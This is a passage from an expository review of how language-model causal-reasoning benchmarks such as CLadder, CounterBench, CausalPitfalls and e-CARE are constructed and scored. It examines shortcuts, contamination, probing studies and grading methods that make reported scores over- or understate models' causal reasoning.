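A model could score 99.8% in the first row without reading the story. The second row shows that remembered facts influenced the answers but did not fully determine them, since a model answering from memory alone should have scored near zero. The 52.1% is harder to interpret because random guessing would score about the same.

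The last column shows the change that helped, which was to have the model first write out the causal graph of the whole story and then have a program answer the question by following the arrows. This nearly removed the effect of conflicting facts and worked about as well for backward stories as for forward ones. When the researchers gave the model its own graph along with the story and asked the question again, the gain on backward stories vanished. Yamin and colleagues suspect that writing out the graph requires attention to the whole story, while a question about one pair makes the shortcut more likely.

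So the low scores on direct questions understated what the models could extract from the text, and the high scores on stories without conflict overstated it. Some of the errors may be defensible. One web story joins a sentence about tired workers in mines and factories to one about accidents as the leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34, and a careful reader might hesitate to say that the workers' fatigue caused those injuries. All three models date from 2024, and the study did not include counterfactual questions.

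### In defence of recall

The example with a correlation of 0.8 also supports a defence of direction questions. Scientists cannot choose between the three models from data alone, so they often rely on what they already know. Recalling that altitude affects temperature is then a legitimate step in causal reasoning, and it is useful to test for it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so a model that had only memorized facts could still fill in the familiar part of a graph and save researchers time.

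They tested this on their four new graphs, using data simulated from the experts' graphs. The statistical method, the PC algorithm, removes the link between two variables if they are independent once certain others are held fixed, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. In the combined method, the algorithm had to keep every link the language model proposed.

| Method (F1 score) | COVID-19, respiratory | Alzheimer's | Swedish buses | COVID-19, complications |
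|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, pair by pair | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.29 | not run |
| Language model, step by step | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC algorithm alone | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The combination did best on every graph, although no method worked on the last one, which has 63 variables. The pair-by-pair row is most like the direction task, but with a third option for "no relation". Its scores are far below 97%, partly because the variables are less familiar, the model had to decide whether a link existed, and even a perfect expert would lose points for indirect causes.

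Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, reject even this use. They argue that language models should never be used to decide whether a causal link exists or which way it runs, because word order, irrelevant details and the distance between two names in the text affect the models' answers. Feeding such answers into a statistical method also undermines the method's mathematical guarantees. They would let a model suggest which causal graphs to examine, then use the data to choose among them.

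Part of their argument is that a language model predicts each word from the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes. This difference proves little, because any joint probability distribution can be written in word order, whatever produced it. Their evidence that answers change with the wording is a better reason for caution. But data alone cannot decide between a model in which A causes B and one in which B causes A when both fit equally well. Someone then has to run an experiment or rely on causal knowledge. In practice, what matters is how reliably a language model recalls that knowledge for the variables in the particular study, which a 97% score on well-known pairs cannot show.

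## Yes-or-no questions built from formal causal models

The questions in CLadder (2023) describe small invented worlds with their own statistics, like the one in the drug example, so a model should not be able to answer them just from having read about altitude or smoking.

### How CLadder makes a question

The program that generates the questions builds each story from a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question. For the drug example, the type could be "average treatment effect", which compares everyone taking the drug with no one taking it. The program also selects whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease in the chance of recovery, so the same numbers can lead to either answer.

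Some questions contain no probabilities. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark. The candle has wax, and the question is whether the room would be dark if no one blew it out. The answer is no. In another version, having a brother darkens the room instead, so causal knowledge is useless and the solver has to follow the rule in the story.

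A researcher who worries that a model has memorized the published questions can generate new ones. In CLadder's own tests, replacing ordinary nouns with nonsense words hardly changed the scores. Clarke and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of several benchmarks that found CLadder among the least vulnerable to shortcuts based on surface language. They count more than 380 citations of the CLadder paper and more than 20 other evaluations that used its data.

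### Comparing the first two probabilities

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and looked for ways to answer them without causal reasoning. The most obvious shortcut is in the treatment-effect questions. Many of these give the probability of an outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. A model can answer by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". It can ignore the graph, the story and any further numbers, though some questions contain seven. When Clarke and colleagues plotted the first number against the second, the "yes" and "no" questions separated almost perfectly. The pattern was very similar for questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it.

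In the drug example, this shortcut gives the wrong answer, because most of the people who took the drug were severe cases. The drug adds 10 points to the recovery rate in each group, but being a severe case costs 40. In general, the two overall rates differ by

10 − 40 × (share of severe cases among those who took the drug − share among those who did not)

In the original example, severe cases make up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients, so the difference in overall recovery rates is 10 − 24 = −14 points. If doctors had instead given the drug to 60% of the severe cases and 40% of the mild ones, those shares would be 60% and 40%, the overall recovery rates 66% and 64%, and the difference 10 − 8 = +2 points. Comparing the overall rates would then give the right answer, even though the difference is only a fifth of the drug's true effect. The comparison gives the wrong answer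 only if the shares differ by more than 25 points, so a yes-or-no question exposes this shortcut only when the confounding is strong enough to reverse the apparent direction of the effect.

The order of the numbers matters too. If a question began with the rates for severe cases, 40% without the drug and 50% with it, comparing the first two numbers would give the right answer even in the original example. That comparison would then fail only if the drug helped the first group listed but did more total harm in the other group.

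Clarke and colleagues do not count the CLadder questions on which the comparison fails, but their results suggest that there are few. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that probably had little or no exposure to CLadder, answered 63.9% of all the questions correctly but 97.3% of the treatment-effect questions. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.1% and 87.6%. A weak model can compare two numbers without having seen the test before, so a high score on the treatment-effect questions is little evidence of causal reasoning.

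Such questions are also common in tests that use random causal graphs. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, checked how often their own generator produced them. They deleted all arrows that lead out of the treatment and looked for any remaining connection between treatment and outcome. If there is none, seeing the treatment and imposing it give the same result, so a plain comparison is right. This is the case in a chain such as rain, wet road and braking distance, but in the drug example the connection through severity remains, so the comparison can be wrong. Before the team adjusted the mix of questions, 73.5% of their treatment-effect questions needed only the plain comparison.

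Qwen3-8B answered 48.6% of those questions correctly, but only 17.8% of the treatment-effect questions that needed more. Longer arithmetic may explain part of this gap, but a single score can still be misleading when both kinds of question carry the same label.

### Answers that the wording or the story fixes

Clarke and colleagues also read the generator's code. Its collider questions give a correlation between two causes of the same effect and ask whether one cause affects the other. The expected answer is always no when the question is whether X affects Y, and always yes when the question is whether X does not affect Y. The generator calculates the correlation printed in the question but never uses it to decide the answer.

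These expected answers are correct, because in a collider neither cause affects the other. A solver who understands colliders will get them all right, but so will a program that only checks for the word "not".

Less obviously, the generator also keeps the signs of causal links consistent. In the public "easy" set, which uses 37 everyday stories, a cause that raises the chance of its effect in one question does so in the others. In the "hard" set, the generator reverses the signs just as consistently. Knowing the story is therefore often enough to predict the answer without looking at the numbers.

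### Small models that learn the patterns

To find out whether a crude program could learn these patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from examples and combines their predictions. Instead of the question's text, the forest received about forty features, such as the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase", "overall" or "not". None of the features described the causal graph. The forest still scored 86.8% on questions it had not been trained on. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% with its reasoning mode and 81.4% without it.

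They also trained four open language models on CLadder's public questions and tested them on the new ones. Before training, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000. The training rewarded only the final yes or no, so the models did not learn to write out steps.

The four models improved at about the same rate, although the largest has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning superficial features, because they would expect a larger model to learn causal reasoning faster. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because all four models might instead have learned to do the right calculation for each type of question.

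Both experiments show that someone with thousands of labeled examples can get a high score from patterns in CLadder's questions. GPT-5.5 received no such examples during the test, so the argument applies to it only if it learned the patterns earlier. Clarke and colleagues consider this likely because copies of CLadder's data are on many public websites, and scores have risen steadily with models' release dates, from slightly above chance to more than 90%. They also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to.

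This evidence is circumstantial, since newer models have also become better at arithmetic and much else. But it doesn't depend on a model having memorized any particular question. GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public sets of questions, about the same as on the new questions, so any earlier exposure to the public ones didn't noticeably help. Learning the generator's habits and real reasoning would each help equally with old and new questions.

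### Questions with missing parts

Clarke and colleagues then ran partial-input tests like those Kavumba and colleagues ran on COPA. They removed the causal graph, the background statement, or both, and gave the incomplete questions to five large models. Without this information the questions have no definite causal answer, yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Clarke and colleagues then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They had expected it to fall to 50%, because no one can calculate the answer without the missing numbers. They conclude that the models were probably not performing formal causal reasoning.

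That conclusion goes too far, because a model might reason about a complete question and guess sensibly when information is missing. A person who reads that 66% of patients recovered with a drug and 64% without it, and must say whether the drug helps, will probably say yes. A better answer would be that the question doesn't say who got the drug, but a yes-or-no format doesn't allow that answer. The small drop shows that the models rarely needed the graph to match the expected answer, which is mainly a problem with the questions.

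A solver can also expect to score above 50% when one of the two numbers is missing. Suppose the two probabilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the solver sees only the second. If it is 0.8, the missing one is lower 80% of the time. A solver who guesses "increase" whenever the visible number is above 0.5, and "decrease" otherwise, will be right 75% of the time on average. CLadder's probabilities surely have a different distribution, but the same kind of guess would work with them.

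Some questions can still be answered after all the probabilities are removed. A deterministic counterfactual question, like the one about the candle, contains no probabilities, and the answer to a collider question follows from the graph alone. These two types make up 14% of the new questions. If the averages cover all ten types, a model that answered both types perfectly and guessed on everything else would score 57%. On the other questions, a model could use causal knowledge about familiar stories, a shortcut that doesn't require having seen CLadder before.

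Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against reasoning. They deleted one word or piece of a word at a time from questions to GPT-5.2 and ran each version 100 times. In one question about how likely an outcome was overall, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100% to about 0%. GPT-5.2 answered an almost identical question correctly in only 8% of runs, and deleting any of several unimportant words raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Someone calculating the answer would not be so sensitive to irrelevant words. GPT-5.2 was probably not using its reasoning mode here, because in that mode it answers 99.1% of this type of question correctly, compared with 74.9% without it.

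### Scores that the known patterns do not explain

Comparing accuracy across the ten question types gives a better idea of what the large models were doing. The OLMo-3.1-32B column shows the model's scores before any training on CLadder.

| Type of question | Number | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 432 | 100% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
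| Effect on those treated | 1,200 | 99.0% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Average treatment effect | 1,200 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Overall probability | 1,200 | 93.8% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Explaining away (links between causes of one effect) | 1,200 | 92.2% | 70.1% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 1,200 | 90.4% | 53.2% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Indirect effect | 1,200 | 81.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
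| Direct effect | 1,200 | 81.2% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Which comparison to make | 74 | 62.2% | 51.4% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 960 | 48.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode scored 94.0%. The superficial features that Clarke and colleagues identified therefore cannot explain this score. There might be subtler patterns that only a language model can pick up, but nobody has demonstrated any.

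The shortcut on collider questions is so simple that a model with much exposure to CLadder should have learned it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning mode scored only 69.7% on them and GPT-5.2 only 58.6%. Similarly, on questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it, the forest scored 99.0%, whereas GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all in reasoning mode, scored between 88.3% and 88.6%. If these models were relying on patterns from the generator, they failed to pick up two of the most reliable ones.

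Reasoning mode raised all three models' overall scores by 9 to 15 points. This suggests calculation more than recognition of a familiar pattern, though a model might also use the extra steps to apply a crude comparison more carefully. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that models trained to reason before answering did significantly better on 1,422 of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals than models trained to answer directly. Neither group had trained on CLadder's questions.

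*RE-IMAGINE* gives some evidence on the other side. It added a sentence to CLadder questions asking the model to suppose that one of the stated facts was different. The best model in each of three families lost about 20% of its accuracy, more than when the added sentence was irrelevant. A model that answers from the usual form of the question would make this kind of mistake. But the change also adds a step, which makes the question harder for anyone. *RE-IMAGINE* found that extra steps did not explain the drop on school mathematics problems. It did not report the same check for CLadder. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

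Errors in the questions also make the scores harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues examined 50 CLadder questions and found 8 that were ambiguous, lacked necessary information or had a wrong official answer. If 16% of all the questions were faulty, a perfect reasoner who had to guess on them would score 84% + 8% = 92%. GPT-5.5 scored higher, which might mean that it had learned the generator's conventions. But the sample is small, and the true share of faulty questions could plausibly be as low as 8%, which would raise the perfect reasoner's score to 96%. A solver may also often fill a gap in a question the same way the generator does, rather than guess.

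So CLadder scores do not establish that a model reasons causally, because it is possible to reach 87% without representing the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues consider it most likely that the best models are exploiting superficial patterns in CLadder, but this does not fit all of their results. The best models may well calculate the answers to some types of question and use a shortcut on others, such as the treatment-effect questions, where both methods usually give the same answer.

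### The scores on CounterBench

If models answer CLadder questions by reasoning, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested models on CounterBench, which has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about counterfactuals. Every large model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, 29 to 44 points below its CLadder score. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' CLadder performance depends on patterns specific to that benchmark.

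CounterBench's stories consist of five to nine events with invented names. In one, Nuv causes Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog. Plog leads to Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk leads to Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would still occur without Nuv. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. A model would answer no if it applied the rule that removing the first cause removes the final effect.

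Exactly half of the questions of each type have the answer "yes". Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions in four hours, so people can solve them with effort.

Results in the paper that introduced CounterBench make the chance-level scores harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier with three kinds of prompt. The first simply asked the question. The second, CausalCoT, comes from CLadder's designers and asks the model to extract the causal graph, identify the type of question and work through it step by step. The third, CoIn, which Chen and colleagues devised, gives worked examples and tells the model to list the causal links, note which facts are fixed, make the hypothetical change, work out each later event in turn and check the result.

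| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types, so its 50% score is weak evidence of whether it can follow a chain of causes. With a different prompt, it answered four in five questions correctly. The CoIn result shows that models can carry out a procedure they are given, not that they can find one themselves. But GPT-4o improved by 23 points with CausalCoT, which names the steps while giving less of the solution.

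CoIn also helped on CLadder, where it scored 79.0% on counterfactual questions, compared with 64.8% for CausalCoT and 64.2% for the plain prompt. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on two Gemini 1.5 models and found similar results for stories that agreed with common sense and stories that did not. CoIn's gains on both tests are some evidence that the tests require a common skill.

Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, so models that normally work through a problem in writing could not do so. GPT-4o scored 52.2% in their test, almost the same as its 52.8% with the plain prompt. A comparison between studies also suggests that the test format affects scores. The open model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored 50.4% on CounterBench when Clarke and colleagues tested it, but 68.3% when Dai and colleagues did. Since the model was the same, the difference must come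 from how the two teams ran the test.

The one-word prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Clarke and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning mode, which lets a model work through the question before it gives its one-word answer, and the models scored only 50.3% and 52.1%. These scores are surprisingly low, because the much older GPT-4o reached 75.8% with CausalCoT, and GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode scored 94.0% on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. The models may have learned something that works only on CLadder, or they may have read CounterBench's rules differently from its designers. For example, "Nuv causes Druk" is meant in CounterBench to imply that Druk cannot occur without Nuv, but the words do not strictly imply this. To find out, researchers would have to examine the models' yes and no answers separately and read their reasoning.

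CounterBench also has shortcuts. The random forest, which performed at chance level on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, better than any of the language models that Clarke and colleagues tested. Their four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on it after training on 4,000 CLadder examples, compared with about 50% before. The forest and these models therefore learned something from CLadder that helped on CounterBench, contrary to the idea that CLadder's patterns work only on CLadder. It could be a superficial pattern that the two tests share or, for the language models, a little real skill. A second benchmark can show which only if it is free of the same shortcuts.

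### When a wrong answer may hide a right inference

The one-word format may hide what a model can do, so it could also be a mistake to conclude from a wrong answer that the model has understood nothing. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked inside models for evidence of this hidden ability. They used CLadder questions that contradict common sense, such as questions describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

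As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that the next layer uses as input. Researchers can train a linear probe to read information from the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts "yes" if the total is high enough. Training sets the probe's weights using questions with known answers and doesn't change the language model.

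Ding and Zhang made two versions of each question, asking whether the first event causes the second and whether the second causes the first. They trained the probe on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it without further training to 80 questions that contradict common sense. In nine models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers to the same questions were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models represented the right answer but failed to express it.

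A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe might find a pattern that has nothing to do with the question. Control probes trained on random answers scored 64% to 69%, about 30 points below the real probe. They scored above chance because some pairs of events occurred in both the training and the test questions. The real probe also scored at least 91.9% at two layers fixed in advance, so its high accuracy did not depend on choosing the best layer.

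A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Ding and Zhang therefore changed the hidden states of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed the component they had identified from the paired questions, the difference between the model's responses to the two versions of a question shrank by 96%. Removing a random component changed the difference by less than 1%. This suggests that the model uses the identified component to tell the two versions apart. But increasing or decreasing that component changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

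They also took 42 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the hidden state with one from a similar question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. They interpret this as evidence that the hidden state carries enough information to correct the answer. But they made the replacement at the model's last layer, and the model computes its next word from that state alone. The procedure therefore copies the other question's answer, which is sometimes also right for the new question.

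Other results weaken the claim that the models knew the answer and reverted to common sense. If that were true, they should have done well on questions where the story agreed with common sense, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 53.7% on those, against 50.0% on questions where the story contradicted it. Several models were biased toward one answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered yes to all 80 questions, and Mistral-7B to 95% of them, while Qwen2.5-32B answered yes to only 19%. GPT-4 showed the same kind of bias when it judged COPA's options one at a time.

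The probe's 97% may also reflect the format of the question, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge was partly confounded with the label the probe had to predict. When they reworded the questions in five ways, a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% on the others, and some combinations were at chance. In a more carefully controlled set of stories that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations, the probe was perfect on a 14-billion-parameter model, but so were the model's own answers, so the probe revealed nothing beyond them.

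The question format mattered a great deal. On questions that contradicted common sense, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one event caused the other, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows, one in each direction. Three models that Ding and Zhang examined more closely scored between 95% and 100% with the arrows. In their description of that analysis, the correct arrow is always option A, so a preference for the first option could have inflated these scores. That preference cannot fully explain them, because accuracy stayed below 40% when the yes-or-no question was rewritten as a choice between A and B, again with the right answer first.

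Choosing the arrow that a story states is closer to reading comprehension than to working out what an action would change. The result resembles that of Yamin and colleagues, whose models did much better after writing out a story's causal graph. In both cases, the models' answers to a direct question understated how well they had identified the causal structure.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the newest models. GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode scored 95.2% on CLadder's public questions that contradict common sense, so it gave few wrong answers there that could hide a correct inference. Researchers outside OpenAI also cannot train a probe on it because they have no access to its hidden states, so they can only change how they ask the question.

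## Asking for an open answer, and grading it

An open-ended causal question can ask for a graph, a number, an explanation or a plan for a study. A model cannot answer it by ranking two sentences or by leaning towards "yes". But grading these answers is much harder than checking a multiple-choice letter.

### What the model has to supply

Two variables allow three causal graphs without cycles: A → B, B → A, or no arrow. Three variables form three pairs with three possibilities each, which makes 27 combinations. Two of these are cycles (A → B → C → A and its reverse), so 25 graphs remain. With four variables, 186 of the 729 combinations contain a cycle, which leaves 543 graphs. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 29,281 graphs for five variables and about 784 billion for eight.

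A random guess among the 543 graphs would be right 0.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a direction question. The 0.2% figure overstates the difficulty for a model that can put the four variables in the order they occur. It only has to choose whether each of the six pairs has an arrow, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 graphs.

Open questions also give a model no options to eliminate. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much elimination helps by merging the options of five reading-comprehension questions into one list of 20. The strongest of eleven models lost 3 points of accuracy and the weakest lost 24.

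The model may also have to work out which variables matter. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that tests this by gradually removing hints. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets, covering 15 challenges in causal analysis. The models answer in their own words. One challenge is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses within subgroups, as in the drug example. The "very easy" version of the question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The "very hard" version asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all 15 challenges, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of ten models, averaged 60.7% on the very easy questions and 17.8% on the very hard ones.

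Some of this drop may come from the grading. An answer on Simpson's paradox earns full marks only if it points out that the overall trend is misleading. The very easy question asks about the paradox directly, but the very hard one does not, so a model that adjusted for the confounder and found the right effect could lose points for not mentioning the misleading trend. The datasets also include the confounder as a column, so even the hardest version only requires a model to notice it, whereas researchers often have to think of a confounder before anyone has measured it.

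### Recall in open answers

Without options to choose from, a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer, but it can still recall it. Srivastava and colleagues gave a model only the names of published causal graphs and asked for all their variables and links. The model reproduced two graphs, "Cancer" and "Earthquake", perfectly. "Cancer" has five variables, so even a model that already knew them would have to choose among 29,281 possible graphs.

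In a similar check, *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano listed the links of the "Asia" graph almost perfectly from its name. It listed 15 links for another network, but only two were among the real 15. A benchmark that mixed famous and obscure graphs would average recalled answers with poor guesses.

A model can also answer from association when it is given the relevant data. CausalPitfalls simulated data on a drink's effect on health and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whichever effect the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases. This is a small demonstration with models from 2024 and early 2025, but it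 shows that models can ignore the evidence when they write their own answers, as well as when they choose from a list.

### Other abilities that an open question requires

Gao and colleagues compared open and closed prompts on EventStoryLine, the collection of event pairs from news reports. In the closed prompt, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about one pair at a time. In three open prompts, they asked it to extract every cause-effect pair from a sentence, and in a fourth, they named one event and asked which others were causally related to it. Precision is the share of the model's causal pairs that the annotators also marked, recall is the share of the annotators' pairs that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

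| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a causal relationship between these two events? | 27.6 | 80.2 | 41.0 |
| List the cause-effect pairs | 4.8 | 16.3 | 7.4 |
| Extract the causal pairs word by word, with an example | 6.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Extract the causal pairs in the form "cause->effect" | 14.1 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| List the events causally related to a given event | 6.3 | 54.0 | 11.3 |

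The open scores are this low even though a pair counted as correct if its cause and its effect each shared at least one word with the annotators' version. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to event extraction. With open prompts, a model must find the events in the sentence as well as judge the links between them, and earlier studies had found ChatGPT poor at finding events.

The closed score was also inflated because the prompt supplied the pairs. The published accuracies imply that about 18% of the pairs are causal, so a model that always said yes would have a precision of 18%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 30. A model could therefore get most of the 41.0 without any judgment. The open prompts supply no pairs to say yes to, and a model also loses points for naming a real causal link that the annotators had not marked. The fall from 41.0 to between 7.4 and 12.0 is therefore a poor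 measure of how much worse GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons without a list.

Newer models also struggle with a harder task of this kind. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each centre on one causal diagram. They removed references to the diagram, told ten models how many variables it had, and asked them to reconstruct it from the text. The average paper has 40,000 characters, and the average diagram has 25 variables and 37 arrows. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 of 0.535.

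Most of the arrows Opus 4.5 drew were correct (precision 0.85), but it missed most of the arrows in the reference diagrams (recall 0.31). Scores remained poor when the models did not have to identify the variables, which Saklad and colleagues take as a sign that causal reasoning is the main difficulty. This separates the two abilities better than Gao and colleagues did. Still, 12% of the variables in the diagrams never appear in the text, and a paper's authors could often have drawn a different, equally reasonable diagram. A missing arrow may therefore reflect their choices more than the model's reasoning.

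Questions that come with data also test programming. When CausalPitfalls let models write and run code, GPT-4.1's average rose from 25.2% to 37.3%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 14.4% to 7.7% because its code often failed. Letting models debug their code once returned these lowered scores to roughly their levels without code.

### Scoring explanations by word overlap

e-CARE includes an open task in which a model reads a cause and its effect and explains the connection. The usual way to grade this automatically is to compare the answer with an explanation written by an annotator. The measure BLEU takes the shares of the answer's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines them by multiplying the four and taking the fourth root. It also penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words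 that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

Gao and colleagues' reference answer for the man who fell unconscious after a blow to the head is "Hit to head caused brain disruption, leading to unconsciousness." The answer "The blow injured his brain, so he passed out" would score zero on BLEU, because it shares only the word "brain" with the reference. The nonsensical "Hit to head caused unconsciousness, leading to brain disruption" would score about 42 out of 100, because it contains all the reference's words and many of the same word sequences. Yet it reverses the causal order, which is what the task is supposed to test.

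Gao and colleagues also had people judge whether a sample of 100 explanations from each model really explained the link.

| Writer | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Explanations that human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on e-CARE | 32.0 | 31.5 | 20% |
| LLaMA 7B, trained on e-CARE | 40.3 | 37.1 | 63% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, trained on e-CARE | 38.5 | 42.8 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.3 | 40.3 | 82% |
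| GPT-4 | 6.47 | 39.8 | 85% |
| People | 35.5 | 33.5 | 89.5% |

GPT-4 has the lowest BLEU score in the table, although its explanations were almost as good as people's. An older, much smaller network scored 18.7, nearly three times GPT-4's score, but the raters accepted none of its explanations. The models trained on e-CARE had learned to imitate its short reference sentences, while GPT-4 wrote longer, more detailed answers in its own words.

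Some reference explanations are poor too. In an item that Yang and colleagues criticize, Mary sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he immediately calls to comfort her. The reference explanation is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions, which is true but does not explain why he called. Such explanations may result from having annotators invent each cause and effect to fit a general statement. Yang and colleagues consider how to grade causal explanations accurately at large scale an open research question.

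Human raters solve the wording problem, but the 85% is still weak evidence of causal reasoning. The model is told that the cause led to the effect and only has to explain why. Every link in this task is real, so a model that reports too many causal links, as GPT-4 did in the yes-or-no tests, is not penalized for it. Gao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is a good causal explainer but not a good causal reasoner.

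### Grading a number and a research design

Numbers are the easiest open answers to grade, and they can expose mistakes that a yes-or-no question hides. When the confounding in the drug example is weak, a model that compares the overall recovery rates will still answer "yes, it helps", but if asked for the size of the effect, its answer would be 2 points instead of the correct 10.

A faulty analysis can still produce a nearly correct number, so *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) grades the design of a study separately from its result. For each of its 174 questions, a model has to specify a research design and estimate the effect. The questions cover 139 real datasets, taken from 73 published papers and three textbooks.

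One question asks whether voting in a city's November 2007 election made people more likely to vote in the January 2008 primary. Comparing people who voted in November with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who care about politics tend to vote every time. But the researchers mailed randomly chosen households an encouragement to vote. Suppose the mailing raised turnout by 8 percentage points in November and by 2 in January (these numbers are invented). If the mailing affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, then voting in November raised the chance of voting in January by 2/8, or 25 percentage points, among the people the mailing persuaded. To answer the question, a model has to notice that a column recording who received which mailing makes this calculation possible.

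Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, which could reason at length and run code.

| Part of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome variable | 96.0% |
| Details specific to the strategy, such as a cut-off value | 90.8% |
| Treatment variable | 87.4% |
| Broad strategy | 81.0% |
| Exact quantity to estimate | 74.7% |
| Variables to adjust for | 70.7% |
| All of the above | 37.9% |

The estimate fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval for 145 questions (83.3%), but only 66 answers had a fully correct design. A grader who looked only at the number would therefore have accepted at least 79 answers whose design did not match the reference. Zhao and colleagues observe in their survey that evaluations of causal tasks often rely on the accuracy of final answers.

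Much of the gap between 81.0% and 37.9% arises because the lower score requires all six parts to be right. If errors in the parts were independent, all six would be right in only 33% of cases. Some of the errors are also arguable or repeated. In 28 of the 44 questions that compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who barely won or lost an election, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy but called the quantity a "local average treatment effect", while the reference answer calls it a "conditional average treatment effect". Economists often use the model's term for this kind of study.

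Another 24 errors come from a single textbook example about home visits to young children. GPT-5.3 classified it as a randomized experiment, whereas the reference answer treats it as an observational study that requires adjustment for 25 variables. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. The model may also have recalled that the data come from a real randomized trial, which researchers later altered to make the groups unequal. Excluding these 24 questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right broad strategy 94% of the time.

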